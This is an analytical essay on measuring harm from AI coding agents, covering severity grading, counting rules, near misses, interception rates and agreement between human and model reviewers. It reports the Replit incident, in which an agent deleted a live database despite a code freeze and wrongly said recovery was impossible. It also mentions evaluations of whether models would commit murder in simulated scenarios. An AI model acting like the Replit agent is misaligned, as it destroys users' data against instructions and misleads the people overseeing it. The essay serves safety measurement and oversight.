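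The Replit case shows how the grade works. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, a ban on any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

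A medium loss seems the best estimate, though the size is uncertain. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but this is poor evidence because the agent was wrong about the rollback. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had been using such tools for only about a week.

| Case | Reversed? | Size | Who bears the loss | When noticed | Grade |
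|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Fully | Medium (estimate) | The user | Apparently after the session | 2-U-L |
| Deleted user pool | No, according to the developer | Unknown | The developer and customers | During the session | 2-T-S to 5-T-S |
| Web shop (invented), 40 double charges of $60 | Fully, through refunds | Medium ($2,400) | Customers | After the session | 2-T-L |

The deletion is one of the best-known failures of a coding agent, but its grade is only 2 because severity is graded by outcome and the data was recovered. A backup existed, and Lemkin tried the rollback even though the agent had told him it would not work. If he had given up, the loss would have been permanent and the grade would be 4. A reviewer who graded the case before the rollback would also have recorded a permanent loss, so a study should set a date for the final grade, such as 30 days after the session.

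The user pool is a range because the published account doesn't state how many customers lost their accounts. An adjudicator could ask the developer, but without an answer, a range is more honest than a guess. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) takes a similar approach to news reports, using a model to extract a lower and an upper bound for the quantity of harm in each incident.

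### When several losses are one harm

Suppose a study of 1,000 sessions records 19 harms, plus one session in which an agent deleted 500 files it should have archived. Counting the deletions as one harm gives a rate of 2.0 harms per 100 sessions. Counting each deleted file as a separate harm gives 51.9, and that one session accounts for 96 percent of the total.

Existing practice tends to merge related harms. Under Griffin and Resar's rules, vomiting and a low platelet count from the same drug count as at most one event. Kumar and colleagues give a campaign of many attacks a single record. Tang and colleagues separate episodes only when they differ in the rule broken, the defect or the developer's correction. They therefore count the deletion of the user pool and the later attempt to delete it again as one episode.

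Merging losses into one harm makes one deleted file look the same as 500. A reasonable rule for agents, again as a proposal, is to count all the losses caused by the same mistake as one harm and record the quantity. If a person tells the agent to stop and it causes the damage again, that would count as a new harm. The Register reported that after Lemkin got his data back, the agent broke another code freeze on 20 July. That was a separate error, but it doesn't add to the count of harms because nobody reported a loss from it.

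News-based collections have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page groups five reports about the Replit deletion into one incident. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A story that stays in the news for weeks may therefore be counted several times.

A harm may occur in one session and be discovered in another, as when an agent corrupts a file on Monday and the user notices on Thursday. Hospitals count such delayed harms when they discover them, so a hospital's rate can change even if its own care does not. At Missouri Baptist Medical Center, adverse events rose from 20.5 per 1,000 patient-days in 2007 to 31 in 2008, and the hospital attributed the increase to events that happened before admission.

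Counting a harm in the session where it is discovered is acceptable for an overall rate but unfair when comparing agents. If a user switched from agent A to agent B before discovering damage that A had caused, the damage would count against B. Where researchers can link the sessions of a project, they should assign the harm to the session that caused it. Under either rule, they must not count the same harm in both sessions.

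**Harm by several agents.** One agent may write a faulty script that another runs on a live system. Perset and Aranda's definition of an incident explicitly includes harm from the interaction of two or more AI systems. Hospital reviewers face a similar case when either of two drugs could have made a patient vomit, and they count one event. An agent study could likewise count one harm in the overall total and list both agents as contributors. The totals for each agent will then add up to more than the overall total, and the researchers should say so.

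### Sessions, actions and hours

Griffin and Resar recommend events per 1,000 patient-days for tracking a hospital over time. They consider the share of admissions with an event easier to explain to lay people but less sensitive to improvement. If a hospital reduces injuries per harmed patient from three to one, that share does not change.

The equivalent rates for agents each have a weakness. A rate per session makes agents with long, difficult sessions look worse. A rate per action makes an agent look safer if it splits its work into many small steps, because harmless steps enlarge the denominator. A rate per hour makes faster agents look worse, since an agent that does the same work with the same harms in half the time has twice the hourly rate. Hours make more sense for an agent that monitors a server all day, because its work has no natural sessions.

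The following invented data show how much these choices matter. One of agent B's 12 harms consists of 500 wrongly deleted files.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Hours of work | 2,000 | 600 |
| Episodes of lost effort only | 300 | 150 |
| Harms (grades 1 to 5) | 20 | 12 |
| Sessions with at least one harm | 10 | 12 |
| Harms of grade 3 or higher | 1 | 4 |

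From these logs, a company could present either agent as the safer one.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms and lost effort per 100 sessions | 32.0 | 16.2 | B |
| Harms per 100 sessions | 2.0 | 1.2 | B |
| Harms per 10,000 actions | 5.0 | 2.0 | B |
| Share of sessions with a harm | 1.0% | 1.2% | A |
| Harms per 1,000 hours | 10 | 20 | A |
| Harms per 100 sessions, counting every deleted file | 2.0 | 51.1 | A |
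| Harms of grade 3 or higher per 1,000 sessions | 1 | 4 | A |

If both agents did the same jobs, the hourly rate is misleading because B finished sooner. The count of deleted files reflects one bad session. B caused fewer harms but A caused fewer severe ones, so the choice between them depends on what the company has to lose. A firm with good backups might choose B, while one that handles other people's money might prefer A.

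There is also little evidence on severe harms. If both agents were equally likely to cause them, five such harms would split four to one or more unevenly about 38 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore choose their main measure before they open the logs, and publish the raw counts so that others can calculate the other measures.

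## What near misses can tell about harm

Severe harms are so rare that a comparison between two agents may be based on only five cases. Near misses are much more common, and industries such as aviation have studied them for decades to prevent accidents. Near misses involving agents could show which dangerous actions to expect and how well the defences work. But the number of near misses depends on the people and safeguards around an agent as well as the agent itself, so it is a poor substitute for a count of harms.

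### Three kinds of near miss

A hazardous action can end without harm because a safeguard stopped it, because a person stopped it, or because of luck. Each kind of near miss leaves a different trace in the log.

| What prevented the harm | Example | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard | A permission rule blocks an agent's command to delete a customer database | A refused command |
| A person | A user sees that the agent is about to run a test script on the live website, and interrupts it | An interruption, often without a reason |
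| Luck | An agent wipes the wrong folder, which happens to be empty | A successful command, usually with no complaint |

A study should count the three kinds of near miss separately, because they differ in how likely they are to lead to harm next time. A permission rule that blocked one deletion will probably block the next, but an agent that deleted the wrong folder when it happened to be empty may next delete a full one. Lucky near misses like this are also the hardest to find, because a program can search for refused commands, but a reviewer has to notice that a successful command deleted the wrong folder.

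An interruption doesn't prove that harm was close. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. The installation might have damaged the user's system or just wasted a minute. An adjudicator would have to judge what harm the installation could have done before calling the incident a near miss.

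### The case for counting near misses

Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, reviewed incident reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to see what hospitals could learn from them. They estimate that near misses are 3 to 300 times as common as adverse events.

Changes are easier to detect in larger counts. If events occur independently, the standard error of a count is about its square root, which is 32 percent of the total for 10 harms but 3 percent for 1,000 near misses. A 20 percent fall from 1,000 near misses to 800 would therefore be clear evidence of a change, while the same percentage fall from 10 harms to 8 could easily be chance.

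People also have less to fear from reporting an event that injured nobody. Investigators can judge such an event more fairly, since a bad outcome tends to make the decisions before it look worse than they did at the time. They can also learn from near misses how people recovered from an error, which Barach and Small think is as useful as learning how the error arose.

Barach and Small's main example is NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system, which by 2000 had collected over 500,000 reports and was receiving more than 30,000 a year. People must report an event within ten days to qualify for protection, and a newsletter publishes excerpts so that other pilots can learn from them. Barach and Small say near-miss reports have helped to improve aircraft, airports, air traffic control and pilot training. But much of their evidence on the benefits of such systems comes from interviews with the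 people who run them, who are likely to think well of them.

Hospitals still struggle to get near misses reported. In *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. In the previous 12 months, 70.5 percent had observed a near miss, yet formal reporting in operating rooms remains limited. Agent logs have an advantage because software can record every blocked command without relying on anyone to report it.

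Reviewers can also look for near misses in records, but a warning sign such as a reverted commit is not always a near miss. Parrinello, Grasso and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* that a review of 14,706 Sicilian hospital charts found a trigger in 5,574 and an adverse event in only 975. They suggest that some triggers without harm directly measure near misses, but this is doubtful for many of them. A blood transfusion was the only trigger in 483 charts. Reviewers linked just two adverse events to those transfusions, and many of the other patients probably just needed blood.

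### Heinrich's ratio

According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, voluntary reporting in hospitals is based on the premise that many near misses precede a major harm and share its causes. Both ideas go back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury.

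*Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* explains that if the ratio of harmless errors to serious harms were fixed, researchers could test a safety measure by counting harmless errors instead of waiting years for enough serious harms. A company could likewise multiply the number of deletions it blocked its agents from making by a constant to predict how many databases it would lose.

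The ratio of near misses to harms isn't fixed. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, compares Heinrich's figures with later ones. A study of 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies found 600 incidents with no visible damage for every serious injury, while an estimate from West German records was about 70,000 near accidents for every death. Some of this difference arises because the definitions and types of work differ. But *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) also found marked variation among studies of medication errors, and a systematic change in British road accidents that contradicts a fixed ratio.

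Minor and major accidents can come from different activities. At a Dutch chemical plant that Wright describes, almost all the injuries that led to lost working time happened during activities such as walking or using the stairs. Better handrails would reduce those injuries without making a chemical leak less likely. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, note that large fatal accidents sometimes occur unexpectedly in industries whose record on minor incidents has levelled off.

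Minor and major harms may still tend to fall together. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book cites a 40-year period in which the frequency of American workplace injuries fell by 80 percent and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities by 67 percent. The most severe cases therefore became about 1.65 times as large a share of all injuries, and a forecast based on the original ratio would have predicted too few of them.

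The ratio for agents also depends on the kind of work they do. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, damage to outside systems such as live websites was hard to reverse far more often than damage to code. If a company moved its agents from editing code to running websites, a prediction of harm based on the old ratio would be far too low.

### Whether near misses and accidents have the same causes

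Near misses could reveal the causes of harm even if they can't predict the number of harms. Wright gives the example of a driver who tries to beat a train at a level crossing. How badly this ends depends on things like the train's speed and weight, but the driver's mistake is the same whatever the outcome. The claim that near misses and accidents have similar causes is called the common-cause hypothesis.

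To test it, Wright collected 240 incidents from one British railway company and sorted them into those with death or injury, those with damage, and near misses. Wright then assigned the incidents a total of 750 causes, drawn from a list of 21, and compared how often each cause appeared in the three groups. Only three causes differed significantly: poor procedures, poor training, and knowledge-based errors, which people make when they have to reason through an unfamiliar problem. Knowledge-based errors made up 10 percent of the causes in incidents with death or injury, but only 2 percent in near misses.

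Wright calls the result "qualified support" for the hypothesis, which seems fair. The sample had far fewer serious accidents than near misses, so the test could have missed real differences. The three differences it did find might come from how people investigated the incidents. Managers held formal inquiries into serious accidents, while drivers reported many of the near misses confidentially and may not recognise their own knowledge-based errors.

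Later tests also lend some support to the idea that near misses and accidents have the same causes, but they don't settle the question. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses in which Dutch trains passed signals at danger. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, found some support in 16 French aviation reports, but thought the links between protective and contributory factors might differ between near misses and accidents.

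The hypothesis may hold only for near misses that could have been serious. Wright describes a study of 371 blood transfusion reports that found no significant difference in causes between near misses and actual events when the actual or potential injury was serious or minor, but did find a difference among events with no ill effects. Potential severity is hard to judge, though. Staff who rated what could have happened for a British railway reporting system judged a third of the incidents potentially fatal.

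Agent logs should make this judgement easier in some cases, since a reviewer can often see which files a blocked command would have deleted. But another reason to expect near misses and harms to have different causes is that safeguards and people stop some kinds of action much more reliably than others, so near misses over-represent the dangers already handled well.

Suppose agents attempt 900 wrongful deletions and 100 leaks of private data. Safeguards and users together stop 99 percent of the deletions but only 10 percent of the leaks.

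| | Deletions | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions | 900 | 100 |
| Stopped (near misses) | 891 | 10 |
| Harms | 9 | 90 |

Leaks make up 1 percent of the near misses and 91 percent of the harms. A company that set its priorities by near misses would work on deletions, which its defences already stop almost every time. Lucky near misses are more informative because, like harms, they got past every defence. For example, if an agent sends a confidential file to an address that no longer exists, nobody receives it, but the company learns that its defences would not have stopped a leak.

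### What interruptions and corrections measure

The best public data on how people stop and correct agents come from Baumann and colleagues, who have collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back after 45.7 percent. Tang and colleagues cite figures of 5 and 41 percent from the first release of the data. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3 percent of turns.

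These figures measure human rescue as well as the agent's behaviour:

pushback = unwanted actions × share that users notice × share of those they object to

The rise from 41 to about 46 percent could come from worse agents, more attentive users or different projects. Between the releases, the number of code repositories in the dataset more than tripled, and the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44 to 59 percent, so it would be wrong to conclude that agents got worse.

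Most pushback probably has little to do with danger. Developers objected most often, in 74 percent of cases, in two types of work. One was the visual design of user interfaces, where taste matters a lot. Interruptions also depend on when people have a chance to look. The step in which an agent finishes its plan and starts to carry it out accounts for 0.1 percent of all tool calls but 14.7 percent of the last calls before an interruption. If a company removed that step, interruptions might fall even though its agents were no better.

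Pushback can also stay the same while more problems get through, because developers can't object to problems they don't see. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code with sessions in which the developer and the agent shared the writing. Developers pushed back about equally often in both, but a security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the code that agents wrote almost alone, compared with 0.15 in the shared code. The scanner detects possible weaknesses rather than harms, and the projects may have differed in other ways.

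Corrections are evidence about the agent when the user stays the same. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns real coding sessions into test tasks in which a program plays the user. More capable agents needed fewer corrections from this simulated user. Correction counts are harder to compare in real use, because people differ in skill and patience and may give their best agents the hardest work.

It is also unclear how often agents would fix their mistakes without help. Among the problems that Tang and colleagues could see had been resolved, 91 percent required the developer to correct the agent explicitly. But their figures leave out any mistake that an agent noticed and fixed before the developer complained. Baumann and colleagues' data leave out sessions in which the developer gave up and discarded all of the agent's work.

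### Reporting hazards, interceptions and harms together

A company can separate how its agents behave from how well its defences work by reporting three numbers: the hazardous actions agents attempted (potential harms), the share that safeguards or people stopped (the interception rate), and the harms that occurred. This is a proposal, not an established practice for agents.

Suppose that agents attempt 200 hazardous actions in 10,000 sessions. Safeguards stop 110 of these and people stop 80. Assume for simplicity that every action that gets through causes harm, so there are 190 interceptions and 10 harms. The company then halves its supervision, and the defences it cuts stop half as many actions as before.

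| | Full supervision | Half the human supervision | Half the human supervision and half the safeguards | Safer agent, half the human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Stopped by a safeguard | 110 | 110 | 55 | 55 |
| Stopped by a person | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Interception rate | 95% | 75% | 47.5% | 75% |
| Harms | 10 | 50 | 105 | 25 |

If an agent attempts the same 200 hazardous actions each time, halving only the human supervision raises the number of harms from 10 to 50, and halving the safeguards as well raises it to 105. The proportional increase is large because the original defences stopped nearly all of the actions, leaving few harms to start from.

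In the last column, the company has switched to an agent that attempts half as many hazardous actions, but people supervise it less carefully because they trust it more. Near misses fall from 190 to 75, while harms rise from 10 to 25. The counts of attempts, near misses and harms together show that the agent improved and the supervision got worse. Near misses alone would suggest a great improvement, and harms alone would suggest that the new agent was more dangerous.

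Real supervision wouldn't follow this arithmetic exactly. People with less time might concentrate on the riskiest actions and still catch more than half of what they caught before. A safeguard might also stop some of the actions they no longer catch. Before a company drops its approval prompts, it could let agents work without them on a copy of its systems and count the hazardous actions that get through.

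Some actions that get through will also be harmless by luck. If 10 of the 50 in the second column hit empty folders, the company should report 40 harms and list the 10 lucky near misses separately. The full calculation is

harms = hazardous actions × (1 − interception rate) × share of the remaining actions that do damage

Unnecessary interceptions make defences look better than they are. If 90 of the 190 stopped actions would have done no damage anyway, the defences stopped 100 of 110 hazardous actions, and the interception rate was 91 percent instead of 95. Harms that nobody notices have a similar effect. If reviewers overlooked another 10 harms, the rate was 190 out of 210, or about 90 percent. The rate would then be only about five points lower, but the agents would have done twice as much harm as the company reported.

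## Whether reviewers agree

Interception rates, severity grades and counts of harm all depend on reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers reading the same log may disagree about whether a deletion was dangerous or routine tidying up. If such disagreements are common, the measured rate of harm depends partly on who read the logs. Hospital researchers check for this by having different people or teams review the same charts without seeing each other's verdicts.

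### Percent agreement, kappa and positive agreement

Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 1,000 agent sessions and decide whether each one contains a harm.

| | B finds harm | B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds harm | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A finds none | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of sessions to which both reviewers give the same verdict. Here it is (10 + 970) ÷ 1,000, or 98 percent, but a reviewer who wrote "no harm" for all 1,000 sessions without opening a log would also agree with reviewer A 98 percent of the time.

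Kappa allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer finds harm in 2 percent of sessions. If they assigned verdicts at random at that rate, they would both choose "harm" in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent of sessions and both choose "no harm" in 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 96.08 percent, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. The lazy reviewer would have a kappa of 0.

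Positive agreement leaves out the sessions that both reviewers consider harmless:

positive agreement = 2 × sessions where both find harm ÷ (A's harms + B's harms)

Positive agreement is 2 × 10 ÷ (20 + 20), or 50 percent. When one reviewer finds a harm, the other finds it half the time. The same calculation for "no harm" verdicts gives a negative agreement of 99 percent.

Percent agreement is much higher than the other two figures because harm is rare. Most of the agreement comes from the 970 sessions in which nobody saw a problem, and these show little about how the reviewers handle doubtful cases. Kappa removes most of the influence of these sessions. When both reviewers find harm in the same share of sessions, p, kappa equals (positive agreement − p) ÷ (1 − p), so for rare harms it is almost the same as positive agreement.

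Disagreement also leaves the rate uncertain. The rate is 1 percent if the study counts a harm only when both reviewers find it, and 3 percent if one reviewer is enough. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* repeats a warning from earlier research that rates from chart review depend heavily on the degree of consensus among reviewers.

Reviewers with the same skill will agree less about harm when harm is rarer. Suppose each reviewer finds 80 percent of true harms and wrongly sees harm in 2 percent of harmless records, and that their mistakes are independent.

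| | Harm in 30% of records | Harm in 1% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 88% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Positive agreement | 76% | 24% |

Percent agreement rises while the other two figures fall sharply. The drop reflects a real problem, because when harm is rare, about 70 percent of each reviewer's "harm" verdicts are false alarms, and two reviewers seldom raise the same one. A kappa from a hospital, where harm is common, is therefore a poor guide to the kappa equally good reviewers would achieve on agent logs.

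A study should publish all four counts from the table of verdicts, because readers can calculate every other figure from them. It should also give positive and negative agreement, and kappa with a confidence interval. In the example of 1,000 sessions, the interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.71, even though both reviewers read every log.

### How well hospital reviewers agree

Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of chart review in *Measurement of patient safety* (2016). In ten studies of the Global Trigger Tool, the mean kappa for whether an adverse event had occurred was 0.65 (range 0.34 to 0.89). In studies that used the Harvard team's method, it was about 0.55. By convention, researchers call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The true averages may be lower, since studies with poor agreement are less likely to be published.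 Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues would have preferred to pool positive and negative agreement, but most of the studies did not publish the counts needed to calculate them.

Agreement between reviewers varies, partly because some work together and others have never met. *Performance characteristics of a methodology to quantify adverse events over time* (Sharek, Parry and Goldmann, 2011) reports satisfactory agreement between hospitals' internal reviewers and an external team, with a kappa between 0.62 and 0.74. *Assessment of adverse events in medical care* (Schildmeijer, Nilsson and Årestedt, 2012) reports a kappa of only 0.45 among five experienced teams from different Swedish hospitals that reviewed the same 50 admissions. The teams also agreed poorly about severity.

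Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues (2013), in *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, measured how well a review team agreed with itself and with a second team. A physician and a pharmacist searched the charts of 250 Dutch patients aged 65 or over for harm from drugs. When they reviewed 25 of the charts again a year later, their old and new findings had a kappa of 0.74. A second physician and pharmacist, trained in the same method, reviewed almost the same 25 charts, and the kappa between the two teams was only 0.24.

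The disagreement between the two teams was not visible in their totals, because one team found 37 events and the other 36. Both teams found 29 of the same events, and 15 more appeared on only one team's list.

The drop in kappa from 0.74 for the repeat review to 0.24 between the teams makes the second team look worse than it was. Positive agreement fell much less, from 94 to 79 percent. Kappa fell so far partly because almost every item in the comparison was an event that at least one team had found. The published percentages imply that both teams found nothing in only about six cases, which puts chance agreement at 61 percent. The sample is also small, and the confidence interval for the 0.24 runs from −0.05 to 0.53.

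A larger test of repeat reviews gave similar results. In *An evaluation of the Global trigger Tool method* (2025), eight Norwegian teams re-reviewed 958 charts in 2023 that they had first reviewed between 2016 and 2018. Their old and new verdicts on whether the patient suffered any adverse event matched in 84.9 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.67. The teams were less consistent about the number of events and their severity. However, Bjørn, Anhøj and Østergaard (2021), in *Test-retest reliability of an experienced Global Trigger Tool review team*, found that one experienced team could not reproduce its own harm rates.

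The Norwegian researchers also calculated Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that corrects less for chance agreement when one verdict dominates. Their AC1 was 0.72, close to their kappa, because harm was common in the charts. For the 1,000 invented agent sessions, AC1 would be 0.98 and kappa 0.49. A company could therefore publish an almost perfect chance-corrected score even if its reviewers agreed on only half the harms.

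On this evidence, a hospital with a stable team of reviewers can usually track its own adverse event rate over time, but it should be wary of comparing that rate with the rate at a hospital that used different reviewers.

### What training, discussion and extra reviewers achieve

Longer training seems to make little difference to agreement. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues compared studies and found a kappa of 0.53 where reviewers had trained for less than a day and 0.57 where they had trained for more than a day. Group size mattered more. Kappa was 0.80 in groups of up to five reviewers and little more than 0.5 in larger groups, even though the small groups had not trained for longer. There were only 20 studies, and those with small groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is plausible because a few people who work closely together can settle on a shared definition of harm.

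Small teams can agree very closely. Dolci, Schärer and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Fall Detection Algorithm With Global Trigger Tool, Incident Reports*, reported a kappa of 0.96 between two nurses who had practised together on 15 charts. The kappa was only 0.25 in a large Dutch review that *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units* draws on. Even when a team agrees, other teams may not share its idea of harm, as the second pair of experts in Klopotowska and colleagues' study suggests.

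Precise questions improve agreement between people who have not worked together. Klopotowska and colleagues' two teams had a kappa of 0.85 on whether a harm was serious, because they used a published scale that describes each severity level for each type of event. They agreed on 9 of the 11 events that a trigger had flagged, but on only 20 of the other 33. For agents, "Did the agent delete a file that the user had not asked it to delete?" should produce more agreement than "Did the agent harm the user?" But the precise question covers fewer harms, and triggers flagged only 36 percent of the drug harms in the Dutch study.

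Consensus meetings settle individual cases, but the agreement they produce is weak evidence of reliability. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement*, a nurse independently reviewed 35 charts and agreed with the original verdict on 30, for a kappa of 0.59. After a closer look, the reviewers agreed on all 35, but another pair might not reach the same verdicts. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three pairs of reviewers began with kappas of 0.14 to 0.33 and reached 0.62 to 0.76 after rating cases again. Klopotowska and colleagues cite earlier evidence that discussion improves agreement within a pair of reviewers but not between pairs. Studies should therefore report agreement figures from before any discussion.

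Adding a reviewer with different expertise can reveal more harms. Of the 118 drug harms that the first Dutch team found, the physician alone noticed 32, the pharmacist alone noticed 28, and both noticed 58. An agent study might pair a software engineer with someone who knows the user's business, since the engineer may not realise that a changed price list will cost money.

Extra reviewers can also reduce false alarms. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians rate 319 case reports to work out how many reviewers must call an outcome an adverse event before it probably is one. If harm occurs in 1 percent of sessions and reviewers are as accurate as those in the earlier table, only 29 percent of a single reviewer's "harm" verdicts are correct, compared with 88 percent when three reviewers decide by majority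 vote.

Using a majority vote to correct reviewers' mistakes assumes that the mistakes are independent. If three engineers all misread the same clause in the instructions, a vote won't correct the error. One Dutch study in Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues' review found that agreement did not improve when two reviewers assessed each chart.

### Agreement about agent logs

Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on agent logs. Two researchers independently labelled a random 100 of the 16,118 episodes, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each question. The team compared those final labels with the ones GPT-5.4 had assigned.

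| Question about the episode | Agreement between the two researchers | Model's match with their final label |
|---|---|---|
| What form did the failure take? | 79% | 84% |
| What caused it? | 65% | 72% |
| How severe was the damage? | 71% | 64% |
| Where did the damage fall? (29 episodes) | 76% | 86% |
| Was the problem resolved? | 92% | 96% |
| Who resolved it? (34 episodes) | 85% | 88% |

The researchers agreed most on whether a problem was resolved, which they could check in the conversation, and least on its cause, which they had to infer. The measure of agreement on form and cause was also strict, because an episode could have several labels and the researchers had to choose exactly the same set to count as agreeing.

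The two columns measure different things: how often the researchers agreed with each other, and how often the model matched their final labels. The model's figure is higher on every question except severity, but because the researchers set the final labels, each of them would match those labels more often than they matched each other. On cause, for example, they agreed in 65 cases. If they settled the other 35 by adopting each person's label about equally often, each researcher would match the final label in 82 or 83 cases, compared with the model's 72. On severity, each would match it in about 85 cases, compared with the model's 64.

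Tang and colleagues report percent agreement rather than kappa because, they argue, kappa can be very low when one label is much more common than the others, even if people usually agree. This problem is well known, and the Dutch drug study shows a mild case of it. But percent agreement can be high by chance when one label is so common. Only about 14 of the 100 sampled episodes had a visible resolution, so someone who always answered "unknown" would have been right about 86 percent of the time. If each researcher marked 14 episodes as resolved, their 92 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.67 and a positive agreement of 71 percent. These figures are respectable, and publishing them would have been more informative than reporting only the 92 percent.

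The small sample is a better reason to be cautious about kappa. Only 14 episodes, or 9 for damage, belong to the rarer category, so a few different labels could change kappa greatly. The remedy is to double-label more of the rare cases, as Tang and colleagues did when they added 20 episodes for each of two questions, where damage fell and who resolved the problem.

The low match on severity matters most for a count of harms. The model graded 90.5 percent of all episodes "effort or trust only", so it probably gave that grade to about 90 of the 100 in the sample. Its grade differed from the researchers' final label in 36 cases. Even if the ten or so episodes it graded differently were all among those 36, the researchers must have rejected "effort or trust only" in about 26 cases.

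If the researchers saw damage in many of those cases, the rate of 6.7 damaging episodes per 100 sessions is too low. But the sample seems to have contained only nine episodes with damage, close to the share the model found overall. This suggests that the researchers more often decided that the log did not show the outcome. If so, severity can't be determined from the logs for far more than the 0.91 percent of episodes that the model reported.

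The two annotators checked whether 200 episodes were genuine and disagreed on 6, an agreement of 97 percent. They eventually rejected about 14, and their agreement on rejections was between about 73 and 82 percent, depending on how they settled the six disputes. Both checks used episodes that the model had already selected, so neither shows whether two people reading complete logs would find the same harms. No published study appears to have measured that.

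### When the reviewer is a model

A company can run a model on the same logs twice and compare the results, much as hospitals test whether a review team repeats its verdicts. High agreement between runs shows that the model is consistent, but it can make the same mistakes each time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions contain a harm. A model finds 8 of them and also flags 20 harmless sessions in which an agent deleted its own temporary files. If it flags the same 28 sessions on the next run, kappa is 1 and positive agreement is 100 percent, but the company reports 28 harms instead of 10.

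People also share biases, but a company can hire reviewers with different backgrounds, whereas ten runs of one model are closer to asking the same person ten times. Using models from several developers helps, although similar training data may have given them similar biases. Tang and colleagues found that models gave the same cause as each other in 60 percent of cases and the same severity in 68 percent, slightly less often than the two researchers did.

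A model can correct some of its own systematic errors when given a narrower task. Tang and colleagues used a second pass to ask the same model only whether the quoted evidence supported each claim, and it rejected nearly half of its earlier findings. Running the first search again would probably have repeated the mistakes.

The choice of grader can substantially affect the results of laboratory tests. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (July 2026) studied how further training changes a model's behaviour in simulated scenarios, including ones that test whether it would commit murder. A validation check showed that their original grader, GPT-4.1, had flagged murder about twice as often as it should have. They switched to one that combined a text search with a Claude Sonnet model.

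The overcount also differed between the trained versions being compared. A grader that doubles every count still preserves the ranking of two agents, but one that overcounts unevenly may not. Suppose agents A and B each cause harm in 20 of 1,000 sessions, and the grader reports 40 for A and 24 for B, perhaps because A describes its actions in more alarming language. A would look much more dangerous than B, and a company that estimated the grader's error only on B's logs would not discover why.

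de la Fuente and Conmy found another problem when they compared results from different batches. One gap of 8.3 percentage points shrank to 0.2 when they measured both versions in the same session. They ran the models together as well as grading them together, so the grader may not have caused the original gap. Researchers with field logs can't run the sessions again, but they can grade both sets of logs in one batch and so remove any difference that comes from the grading.

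### A review protocol for agent logs

The following protocol adapts these methods to agent logs. It is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Write a codebook and try it out.** The codebook contains the definitions, counting rules and examples that reviewers follow. Several people apply it independently to the same practice logs, and the team rewrites any rule that divides them. Kannukene and colleagues planned such a trial with 12 clinicians and five cases, and required a kappa of at least 0.60. Five cases are too few for a stable figure, so an agent study should use more.
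2. **Freeze the codebook before the real review.** In the interviews that *Strengths and weaknesses of working with the Global Trigger Tool method* describes, hospital teams had adapted the tool over time to make it more reliable and useful. Such changes may improve the reviews, but they also make this year's rate hard to compare with last year's. If a rule has to change, the team should regrade a sample of old logs under the new rule.
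3. **Review a subsample twice, blind.** The second reviewer should not know the first verdict, whether a person or a model gave it, or which agent produced the log, as far as the team can conceal that.
4. **Record the independent verdicts before anyone discusses them.** An adjudicator then settles the differences. The study publishes agreement from before the discussion and bases its rate on the final verdicts. If a model fails to return a verdict, the team runs it again or reports the verdict as missing. de la Fuente and Conmy publish no rate at all when a grading call fails, because counting the failure as "no harm" would make the model look safer.
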